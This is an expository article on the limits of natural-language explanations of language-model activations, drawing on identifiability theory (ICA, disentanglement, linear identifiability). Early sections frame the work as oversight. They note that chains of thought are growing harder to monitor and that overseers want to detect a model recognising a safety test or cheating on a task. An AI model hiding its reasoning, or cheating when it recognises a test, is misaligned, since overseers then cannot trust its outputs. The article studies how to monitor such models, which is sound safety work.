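# Identifiability Limits on Natural-Language Explanations of Neural Network Activations

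## Turning activations into text, and what a unique meaning would be

A large language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer alters the lists, and the last gives a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. Since 2024, several research groups have trained language models to describe activations in plain English, and the AI company Anthropic now uses these descriptions when it examines a new model before release. The descriptions are fluent and sometimes startling, but how far the activation determines their content is an open question. Several incompatible descriptions of the same activation might all pass the test researchers use to judge them, which statisticians would call a failure of identifiability.

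### Numbers inside the model

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) works with GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. Even so, a paragraph of a hundred tokens produces 1,200 activations, or nearly a million numbers. Recording them is trivial, as Munigety remarks, but nobody can in general read them the way one reads a sentence.

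One reason to turn activations into text is that what a model writes is becoming a poorer guide to its workings. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and overseers have relied on reading it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and cites a finding by OpenAI that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens in the activations, anyone who wants to know whether a model has recognised a safety test or cheated on a task has to examine them.

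Three older tools each give a partial view of activations, but none produces sentences. A probe is a simple, usually linear, classifier that researchers fit to read one property from activations, such as whether a film review is favourable, so someone must think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a few entries from a learned dictionary, but the entries have no names, so a person or another model has to name them afterwards by looking at the passages that activate them. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as though it were the last layer's output and reads off the most likely tokens.

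### Getting sentences out of a language model

The simplest way to turn an activation into text requires no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into the model's computation on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", at the position of the placeholder X. The model then continues as if the second prompt had named whatever the activation represents. When this was done layer by layer for the last token of "Alexander the Great", the output moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the last layer.

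The weakness of the untrained method is that the model has never had to interpret an activation supplied in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats this as a problem of inputs outside the training distribution, with fine-tuning as the remedy. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, used labelled answers for this fine-tuning. They first instruct the target model (the model whose activations are under study), for instance to talk like a pirate. They record activations from the conversation that follows and pair them with a question, such as what tone the assistant takes, and with the answer, which they know from the instruction. A second model then learns to give that answer from the activations.

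Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the diet. An activation oracle is a model that has learned from labelled examples to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own state $u$ at the placeholder, scaled so that the two have equal length:

$$u' = u + \lVert u\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

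The oracle's training data combined LatentQA with yes-or-no classification questions and a task that needs no annotator, in which the oracle predicts up to twenty tokens that came before or after the activation. The mixture had about a million examples.

In this family of methods, the training label determines which explanation is correct. If a model was instructed to talk like a pirate, the oracle is trained to answer "like a pirate" rather than "like a lawyer". But labels exist only where researchers already know what the answer should be. Nobody has a set of activations correctly labelled with what the model was planning, so an oracle has to answer questions about planning by generalising from the questions it was trained on.

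### The natural language autoencoder

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May, describes a method meant to avoid this dependence on labels. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and then reproduce the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is an activation and the code is English text. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text, which is called an explanation whether or not it is true. A second model, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation. The explanation counts as successful if the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

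The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a special token where the vector belongs. A model ordinarily looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the first layer. The researchers replace the special token's embedding with the activation $h$, scaled to length one and then multiplied by a fixed constant. In their open models, this makes the vector large compared with an ordinary embedding. They suspect that the size helps the vector pass through the early layers undisturbed, but they have not studied this closely. The verbalizer then runs as usual and samples an explanation $z$ of four or five short snippets, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. Because it samples, a second run on the same activation can give a different text.

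The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after layer $\ell$, the layer from which $h$ came. (In the three Claude models that the team evaluated, this layer is two-thirds of the way through the network.) The reconstructor's only input is the explanation, placed inside a fixed prompt. The researchers take its layer-$\ell$ activation at the last token of that prompt, multiply it by a learned matrix, and add a learned vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, say that this affine map is used because activations from reading a description lie in a different region of the space from activations from reading the original text. The map takes the first region to the second.

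Training tries to make the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible on average. With AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\,\right],$$

where the first average runs over activations from a large body of text and the second over the explanations that the verbalizer might sample for each. To make the number comparable across models, the team reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

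$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a baseline that always returns the mean. This baseline scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. If the baseline's error were 0.50 and the autoencoder's 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Both formulas compare vectors with vectors, and the explanation enters only as the reconstructor's input.

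If training starts from unaltered copies of the target model, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a layer-$\ell$ activation in place of a word, and training becomes unstable. Both copies therefore go through a warm start of supervised training on texts that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote about the passages that produced the activations. The verbalizer learns to produce the text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the text. This alone brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4.

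After that, training no longer uses the Claude-written texts and instead aims to reduce reconstruction error. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with sampled explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the discrete words it samples, so there is no gradient to follow from the error back to those weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. For each activation, it samples a group of explanations, each explanation gets a reward that rises as its reconstruction error falls, and the update makes the better-scoring texts more probable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) follows the same recipe on the open model Qwen3-8B, with eight explanations per group and 500 rounds of training.

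A second term keeps the verbalizer from wandering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and training charges the verbalizer for the divergence between its current distribution over next tokens and the one it had just after the warm start. Leaving aside a logarithm that the original recipe applies to the error, the verbalizer maximises

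$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{AV}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The FVE climbs roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so that each doubling of the training buys about the same gain, and the finished Claude autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, the climb from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

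Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit as concurrent work. It also has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and its training also combines a supervised warm start with reinforcement learning for reconstruction under a KL penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar architecture, the Consistency Lens, in 2023.

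Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that "nothing in this objective" requires the explanation to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation to the content of" the activation. They credit the warm start and the KL penalty with keeping the text in intelligible English. Because the objective doesn't measure meaning, any meaning in the text must come from what the two copies inherit from the target model, the warm start, and the penalty for moving away from that start. Together, these influences, which we will call the prior, make some texts more likely than others before any reward arrives.

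### When the evidence leaves one answer

Someone adds two numbers and reports only the sum, 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or −90 and 100. Repeated or noise-free measurements of the sum would not help, because many pairs add up to exactly 10. The two numbers are therefore not identifiable from the sum. If the person also reports the product, 21, the numbers must be 3 and 7, though their order is still unknown. If the order doesn't matter, the numbers are said to be identifiable up to a swap. In general, something is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, or one up to a known and harmless ambiguity.

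A learning procedure returns an answer even when the evidence doesn't determine one. Suppose a computer searches for $x$ and $y$ by gradient descent, taking many small steps down the slope of the error $(x+y-10)^2$. The slope is the same in the $x$ and $y$ directions, so every step changes both numbers by the same amount, and their difference never changes. A search that starts from (0, 0) ends at (5, 5), and one that starts from (8, 0) ends at (9, 1), both with an error of zero. Someone who ran the search a thousand times, always from (0, 0), would get 5 and 5 every time and could easily conclude, wrongly, that $x$ and $y$ must both be 5.

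Repeatability is a natural way to test for identifiability in practice. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder near-identifiable if training on the same distribution gives nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes every time, and describes this as a "bare minimum" for certain uses. That minimum is sensible, but runs that share a starting point may agree because of it, so learning what the data contribute requires varying the starting point.

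In an NLA, the reconstruction score corresponds to the sum, the explanation's content to the addends, and the warm start to the starting point of the search. The analogy could fail because a language model that already knows English can't vary as freely as a number can. A reconstructor built from the target model may work well only with texts that mean roughly what they appear to mean. That would be a further assumption, like being told the product, and it would need its own evidence.

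### Wording, claims and truth

Asking whether an activation has a unique meaning in English raises several questions. One passage that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their warm start describes the arrest of officials at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off mid-name, at "Annals of the Jos". A verbalizer given the activation from that point might write "a chronicle of a purge at the Joseon court". A second run might give "history of dynastic Korea, officials under arrest at the palace". A third might give "a chronicle of a purge at the Ming court", which would put the scene in China.

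The first two differ in wording, which is a harmless ambiguity, like the order of the addends. Even a single trained verbalizer can word its explanation of the same activation differently each time, because it samples its text. The reconstructor is also robust to a good deal of variation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly.

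It is harder to say whether the claims are unique once paraphrases count as one, because this depends on what uniqueness could reasonably mean. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, models truth as a relation between activations and accounts, in which each activation has many true accounts and each account may be true of many activations. Write $A(h)$ for the set of accounts true of $h$. If an account belongs to the set, so does everything that follows from it, including "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation and therefore uninformative. Paraphrases form clusters within the set. An explanation of at most 500 tokens can report only part of $A(h)$, so two good explanations may well report different parts, one mentioning the arrests and the other the formal style of the chronicle. Uniqueness should not require a verbalizer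 to report the same part every time. But an explanation that sets the passage at the Joseon court contradicts one that sets it at the Ming court. If the two reconstruct the activation about equally well, the score gives no reason to prefer either, so something other than the score determined which one the verbalizer produced.

A unique explanation can still be false. Every run from every starting point might produce "Ming" because the procedure makes the same mistake each time. But an explanation must be identifiable before its score can support its truth. At most one of two contradictory claims is true, so a test that both pass is not evidence for one over the other.

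### What a transcript can settle

Reading the passage is enough to settle the dispute between Joseon and Ming, without any interpretability. Denamganaï calls this kind of truth transcript-level, because the text that the target model received is enough to decide it. "The user asks about trademark compliance" is another example. A processing-level claim concerns what the model computes, plans or relies on, and the model's input does not settle it. An example is the claim that the model is relying on an earlier mention of the Annals to complete the broken-off name.

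The same few characters can give rise to both a fact about the text and a fact about what the model would have done without them. Bazzani and Mossing show a model 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marks the correct answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. Whether the square is beside the right answer is a fact about the text. To find out if the square caused the model to answer wrongly, they rerun the last question without the misleading mark and check whether the answer changes.

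Experiments can therefore test some processing-level claims indirectly. The hint is a favourable case because it needs only one clean comparison, but much of what an overseer would like to know allows no such comparison. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no ground truth for whether a model believes it is being tested, because the belief is unobservable. They instead changed the inputs in ways that should strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the explanations changed to match. This evidence is indirect, and weaker than checking the explanations against a known answer.

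Even for transcript-level claims, checking the passage shows only whether a claim is true of the text, not whether it came from the activation, which need not encode every detail of the input. A verbalizer that recovered the words "Joseon" and "arrested" could add a king and a palace from general knowledge and be right. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related difficulty with oracles, which can rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text.

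Denamganaï points out that an overseer who already has the transcript can benefit only from an explanation's processing-level claims, which cover what the transcript doesn't show. But the errors readers can easily catch are errors about the transcript. Anthropic concedes that the same kind of error could extend to claims about the model's internal reasoning, where it would be harder to detect. Using a verbalizer's accuracy on the passage to judge its accuracy on the reasoning assumes that its error rates are similar on both, and reading the passage cannot test that assumption.

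## What can be recovered from data alone: results on latent variable models

A psychologist may want to infer people's abilities from their test scores. A latent variable model treats such abilities as unobserved quantities, called latent variables or sources, that produced the data through some function. The task is to recover the sources from the data. An autoencoder that compresses an activation into a code raises a similar problem, since its users hope that the code reflects what the activation represents. Statisticians have studied since the 1950s when the data determine the sources uniquely. For most flexible models they don't, unless the researcher adds an assumption or a further kind of data.

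Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, state identifiability formally for a model with parameters $\theta$. Any two parameter values that produce the same distribution of data must be equal:

$$P_{\theta_1}=P_{\theta_2}\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta_1=\theta_2.$$

The model of an ordinary biased coin is identifiable because its only parameter is the long-run share of heads. A simulated coin provides a counterexample. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No fitting method can therefore recover $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately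 from the tosses.

### Linear mixing

Suppose that two abilities, $s=(s_1,s_2)$, produce two test scores, $x=(x_1,x_2)$, through $x=As$. The matrix $A$ holds the contribution of each ability to each score, and the psychologist knows neither $A$ nor $s$. Suppose also that the abilities are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Take any rotation $R$. Its transpose $R^\top$ undoes it, so

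$$x = As = (AR^\top)(Rs).$$

The matrix $AR^\top$ with the sources $Rs$ therefore fits the scores exactly as well as $A$ with $s$. The new sources also satisfy the assumptions, because independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after a rotation.

A turn of 45 degrees can change the psychologist's whole account. Let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad AR^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&\sqrt2\\\sqrt2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

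With $A$, both tests depend on both abilities: $x_1=s_1+s_2$ and $x_2=s_1-s_2$. With $AR^\top$, each test depends on only one ability: $x_1=\sqrt2\,t_2$ and $x_2=\sqrt2\,t_1$, where $t_1=(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $t_2=(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$. Each $t$ has variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. Someone who scores 2 and 0 has abilities of 1 and 1 on the first account and 0 and 1.41 on the second, and test scores from any number of people could not show which account is right.

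Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotation by assuming that the sources are independent but not Gaussian. Suppose each ability is spread evenly between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which again gives a variance of 1. The cloud is now a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. The rotated sources are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When $t_2$ takes its largest value, both original abilities are at their maximum, so $t_1$ must be 0. The psychologist can therefore reject the rotated account because it violates the independence assumption.

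The general argument is short in two dimensions. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the densities of the two sources, and rotate the sources by an angle $\varphi$ to get $t_1$ and $t_2$. If these are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of $t_1$ plus a function of $t_2$. Differentiating it once by each must then give zero:

$$\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi\,\big[(\log p_1)''(s_1)-(\log p_2)''(s_2)\big]=0\quad\text{for all } s_1,s_2.$$

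For Gaussians of variance 1, both second derivatives equal $-1$ everywhere, so the bracket is zero and any angle works. If either density isn't Gaussian, its second derivative varies, so the bracket is nonzero somewhere. Then $\cos\varphi\sin\varphi$ must be zero, which leaves only multiples of 90 degrees, and those only swap the sources or flip their signs. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the result for any number of sources, at most one of them Gaussian, assuming finite variances and log-densities with continuous second derivatives. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain unknown. Scale can't be recovered because doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves the data unchanged.

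### Nonlinear mixing

Neural networks are nonlinear, so the more relevant model is $x=f(s)$, where the sources $s$ are independent and $f$ may be any smooth, invertible function. Recovering $s$ from samples of $x$ is called nonlinear ICA. Assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian no longer makes them identifiable.

The reason is a construction that Darmois published in 1952. People's heights and weights, for example, are correlated. Let $z_1$ be a person's height, and let $z_2$ be the person's weight percentile among people of exactly that height. Whatever the height, $z_2$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. Together they also determine height and weight, so height qualifies as an independent source. But starting with weight and taking height percentiles makes weight qualify too, and the same construction works for height plus weight or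 almost any other smooth combination. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes it as absurd that independence alone would let any observed variable count as a source. Assumptions about the shape of the distributions don't exclude these answers, because stretching $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately can give each of them any shape.

In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, a conference paper with a journal version in 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed more generally that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. The paper shows how to construct families of these solutions, which differ by much more than the order and scale of their components.

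By 2018, researchers were training autoencoders on unlabelled pictures in the hope of disentanglement, where each factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour, gets its own coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the pictures alone cannot guarantee this. If $z$ has $d>1$ independent coordinates and a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ (formally, $\partial f_i/\partial u_j\neq0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$).

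Their proof reuses the rotation of a Gaussian cloud. They first replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then stretch each uniform coordinate into a standard Gaussian. The cloud is now round, so they rotate it by a matrix with no zero entries. They then reverse the first two steps.

Suppose that $z_1$ is the size of a shape and $z_2$ its brightness, both already uniform. A shape with size 0.5 and brightness 0.9 becomes (0, 1.28) after stretching, (−0.91, 0.91) after a 45-degree rotation, and (0.18, 0.82) after the stretching is reversed. A shape with the same size and brightness 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0.5) after the same steps, so changing only the brightness changes both new coordinates. Linear ICA would rule out a rotation of the original square distribution, but here the stretching makes the distribution rotationally symmetric before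 the rotation is applied.

A decoder that first applies the inverse of $f$ and then draws as before produces the same pictures from the new coordinates. A method that uses only pictures therefore cannot distinguish the two descriptions, and a code that separates size from brightness in one mixes them in the other. The theorem covers latent variables with independent coordinates, and Locatello and colleagues expect that it extends further. They leave open that disentanglement can work in practice, since real pictures may have structure that a method happens to suit. But the method then needs an inductive bias, a preference among solutions that fit equally well, that matches how the data arose.

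### Twelve thousand training runs

Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model whose encoder outputs a distribution over codes and whose training pulls the codes towards a simple Gaussian. Each variant changes the training objective in a way intended to separate the factors. The team trained every variant with the same architecture on seven sets of images, such as simple shapes, cars, and shapes set against patches of Munch's *The Scream*. On each set, they used 50 random seeds for each of six penalty strengths, which produced more than 12,000 models in total. The seed fixes the random choices in training, including the network's initial weights. Since the factors behind every image were known, the team could score how well each code separated them.

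On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often beat a run with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

Someone without access to the true factors would need another way to identify the runs that happened to turn out well. Locatello and colleagues tried four quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, and none was reliable. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one labelled data set and using them on another. They measured how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one, so about 50% would mean no benefit. The figure was 80.7% with a new seed but the same data and score, 59.3% with the same score on different data, and 54.9%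 when both the data and the score changed. Even with a good setting, one would still need a way to tell good seeds from bad ones.

The images were toy-like, and the team fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so particular methods might have done better with more tuning. Whether a code counts as "well separated" also depends partly on the definition. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the journal version, reports that the available scores do not always agree on which codes are disentangled. Still, a natural language autoencoder also learns to reduce reconstruction error, which here did not indicate which codes had separated the factors. These VAEs started from random weights, whereas a verbalizer starts from a trained language model, so the 41% can't be assumed to apply to verbalizers.

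### Data and assumptions that restore uniqueness

One remedy is to observe an auxiliary variable $u$ with each data point, such as a class label, the time, or the environment the data came from. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach, assuming that the sources $z$ are independent given $u$ and that $u$ changes their distributions. In the example of the two tests, suppose that the scores come from two schools. Both abilities have variance 1 at the first school, but at the second $s_1$ has variance 4 while $s_2$ still has variance 1. The rotated sources are independent at the first school, but their covariance at the second is $(4-1)/2=1.5$, so the psychologist can reject the rotation.

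The theorem allows nonlinear mixing with noise, $x=f(z)+\varepsilon$, under four conditions:

- The characteristic function of the noise (its Fourier transform) is zero at most on a set of measure zero.
- The function $f$ never sends two different $z$ to the same value.
- The variable $u$ acts on each source through $k$ functions of that source, for instance $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ if both mean and variance change. These functions are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent.
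- For $n$ sources, there are $nk+1$ values of $u$ whose effects on the distributions are different enough to make a certain $nk\times nk$ matrix invertible. Ten sources with changing means and variances would need 21 values.

Write $T(z)$ for the list of all these functions. If two models give the same distribution of $x$ for every $u$, their sources satisfy

$$T(z)=A\,\tilde T(\tilde z)+c$$

for an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$. With some further smoothness, and provided that $k\ge2$ or that the single function is not monotonic, the matrix only reorders the sources. What remains unknown is their order and a separate distortion of each one. The main exception is Gaussian sources whose means alone change. If the second school's pupils merely had a higher average $s_1$, the averages of $t_1$ and $t_2$ would shift too, but the two would stay independent, and the rotation would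 survive.

In simulations with five sources and 40 values of $u$, the correlation between true and recovered sources exceeded 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues originally stated that the theorem also held for discrete observations, which would include text. They later withdrew the claim after finding an error in its proof, although their experiments suggest it may be true.

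Time can serve as the auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that if each source has its own pattern of correlation from one moment to the next, a recording can be enough to separate the sources, up to their order and a monotonic rescaling of each.

Pairs of observations help in a similar way. Suppose the psychologist tests people twice, and $s_1$ stays the same between the tests while $s_2$ changes. Both rotated sources would then change, so neither could be $s_1$. However, if several sources always stay the same together, the pairs can't separate them from one another, and any invertible mixture of them would fit.

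Interventions reveal more than observation because the researcher changes a variable instead of waiting for it to vary. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a simple case in which observation fails. For two standardised Gaussian variables, "the first causes the second" and "the second causes the first" have the same likelihood and explain the same variance. A researcher could tell which is true by setting the first variable and checking whether the second changes. Interventions can also separate latent variables, but the researcher often doesn't know which variable an intervention has changed. The order and scale of the variables then remain undetermined.

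The last option is to restrict the mixing function. Linearity is the strictest restriction, and with non-Gaussian sources it leaves only their order, sign and scale undetermined. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, that the 1999 article with Pajunen also gave an identifiable version of nonlinear ICA that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. That version assumes two sources and a mixing function that preserves angles, and the sources are then unique up to a rotation. Anyone who uses such a result has to argue that the real mixing function belongs to the restricted class, which is difficult when nobody has observed that function.

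### The last layer of a language model

A language model turns a context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, its activation at the last layer, and stores another vector $g(y)$ for every possible next token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked how much two models of this form can differ internally if they make exactly the same predictions. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

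$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=(g(a)-g(b))^\top f(x).$$

If a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, it also gives the same ratios. Let $M$ be the length of $f(x)$. Choose $M$ pairs of tokens and put the differences $g(a)-g(b)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$, and those of the second model into $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$ for every context. If both matrices are invertible,

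$$f(x)=A f'(x),\qquad A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top.$$

The two models' last-layer activations are the same up to one invertible matrix. This result requires that suitable token pairs exist, which is called the diversity condition. The condition is easy to meet because even the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while each of its activations has only 768 numbers.

Recovering a representation only up to an arbitrary matrix leaves more ambiguity than linear ICA, which leaves only order and scale undetermined. A single coordinate of $f(x)$ need not correspond to any single coordinate in the other model. But if a linear probe can read something from one model's last layer, another linear probe can read it from the other model's last layer, because the matrix $A$ converts one probe into the other.

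The theorem covers only the last layer. Earlier layers can differ between models in more complicated ways, provided that later layers compensate. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much closer to being linearly related than three earlier ones. The layer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain in the Claude models is an earlier one, so the theorem does not apply to it.

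*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes agreement between two models from agreement between a model and the process that generated the data. It notes that Roeder and colleagues relate one learned representation to another, whereas identifiability theory usually relates a learned representation to the true latent variables behind the data.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to make the second connection for text. They assume that discrete concepts $c$, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. A reader of the context could then assign a probability to each combination of concepts, $p(c=c_i\mid x)$. Their theorem states that the last-layer activation of a model that predicts perfectly is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of these probabilities:

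$$f(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)]_i+b.$$

The approximation needs the diversity condition and three others. First, the context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. Second, the distribution over concepts must differ very little between the tokens used in the proof, which is demanding because $A$ is built from those same differences. Third, adding one of those tokens to the context instead of another must not change the probability of any combination of concepts by a large factor. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem in simulations and in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

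Even if every condition holds, the formula gives activations from concepts and may not be reversible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while an activation has a few thousand numbers. The matrix $A$ must therefore map many different sets of log-probabilities to the same activation, so the activation alone would not determine the probability of every combination.

### Recovering a few concepts

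Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, set the more modest goal of recovering only the concepts that someone cares about. They treat a concept as a direction $a$ in the latent space. All data with the same value $b$ of the concept satisfy $\langle a,Z\rangle=b$, so they lie on a flat surface (an affine subspace). If $a$ stands for redness, pictures of pale red objects lie on one surface and pictures of dark red objects lie on a parallel one.

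The researcher filters a general data set, with some noise, to get further data sets, called environments, in which particular concepts have particular values. Then $n$ one-dimensional concepts are identifiable, typically from $n+2$ environments, if the function from latent variables to data is one-to-one and differentiable, the filtering noise is Gaussian, the concept directions are linearly independent, and the environments combine the concepts in sufficiently varied ways. Adapting the proof of Khemakhem and colleagues would require $2n+1$ environments. To find five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions, Rajendran and colleagues need about seven data sets, while methods that recover the entire space need about 1,000.

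Each concept's value is unique up to scale and a constant shift. The theorem does not determine the order of the concepts or the linear coordinates of the latent space, and it gives no information about directions that the filtering never varied. In synthetic tests, the correlations between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

They also applied the idea to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, by shifting its activations along a direction associated with truthful answers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing steering method. This experiment assumes that truthfulness is a direction in the model and doesn't test whether the direction is unique.

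### Models that nearly agree

Two models trained separately never make exactly the same predictions, so the practical value of the theorem by Roeder and colleagues depends on what happens when predictions are close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that a small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee that a linear map relates their activations. For example, one model's activations might form clusters, each pointing towards the vector of the token that should come next. A second model could have the same clusters and token vectors, rearranged together so that every context still points to the right token but that token has different neighbours. With a suitable rearrangement, no linear map turns one set of activations into the other. If the token vectors in both models are then made longer, both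 models give the right token a probability close to 1, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero while the activations stay as different as before.

Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still represent their inputs differently. Nielsen and colleagues also found that some image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 data set performed about equally well despite having substantially different representations. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations. This is encouraging for large models, but it is an empirical tendency without a theoretical guarantee.

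KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to tokens that both models consider very unlikely, even if the models rank those tokens quite differently. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace it with a distance between logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough on average, their last-layer activations must be nearly linearly related. KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every token always has a probability of at least some $\tau$ below one third, but only through

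$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

If a model gives some token a probability of one in a billion, the factor multiplying $d_{\text{KL}}$ is about 1.7 trillion, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

Student networks trained to match a teacher's logits kept more of its linear structure than students trained with KL divergence, the usual objective. On a set of images with labelled attributes, linear probes on the KL-trained student had extremely low accuracy. A network can evidently learn to nearly match its teacher's outputs without keeping the teacher's concepts in a form that a linear probe can detect.

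### Vectors without names

These theorems all conclude that two vectors agree up to reordering, rescaling, distortion or multiplication by a matrix. None of them assigns an English word to anything, so people have to supply the words. "Dark red" comes from whoever filtered the pictures, and "size" from the program that drew the shapes. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a concept might take the values "sports" and "politics". Swapping those two names throughout the model would leave every probability unchanged, so no amount of text could show which name belongs to which value.

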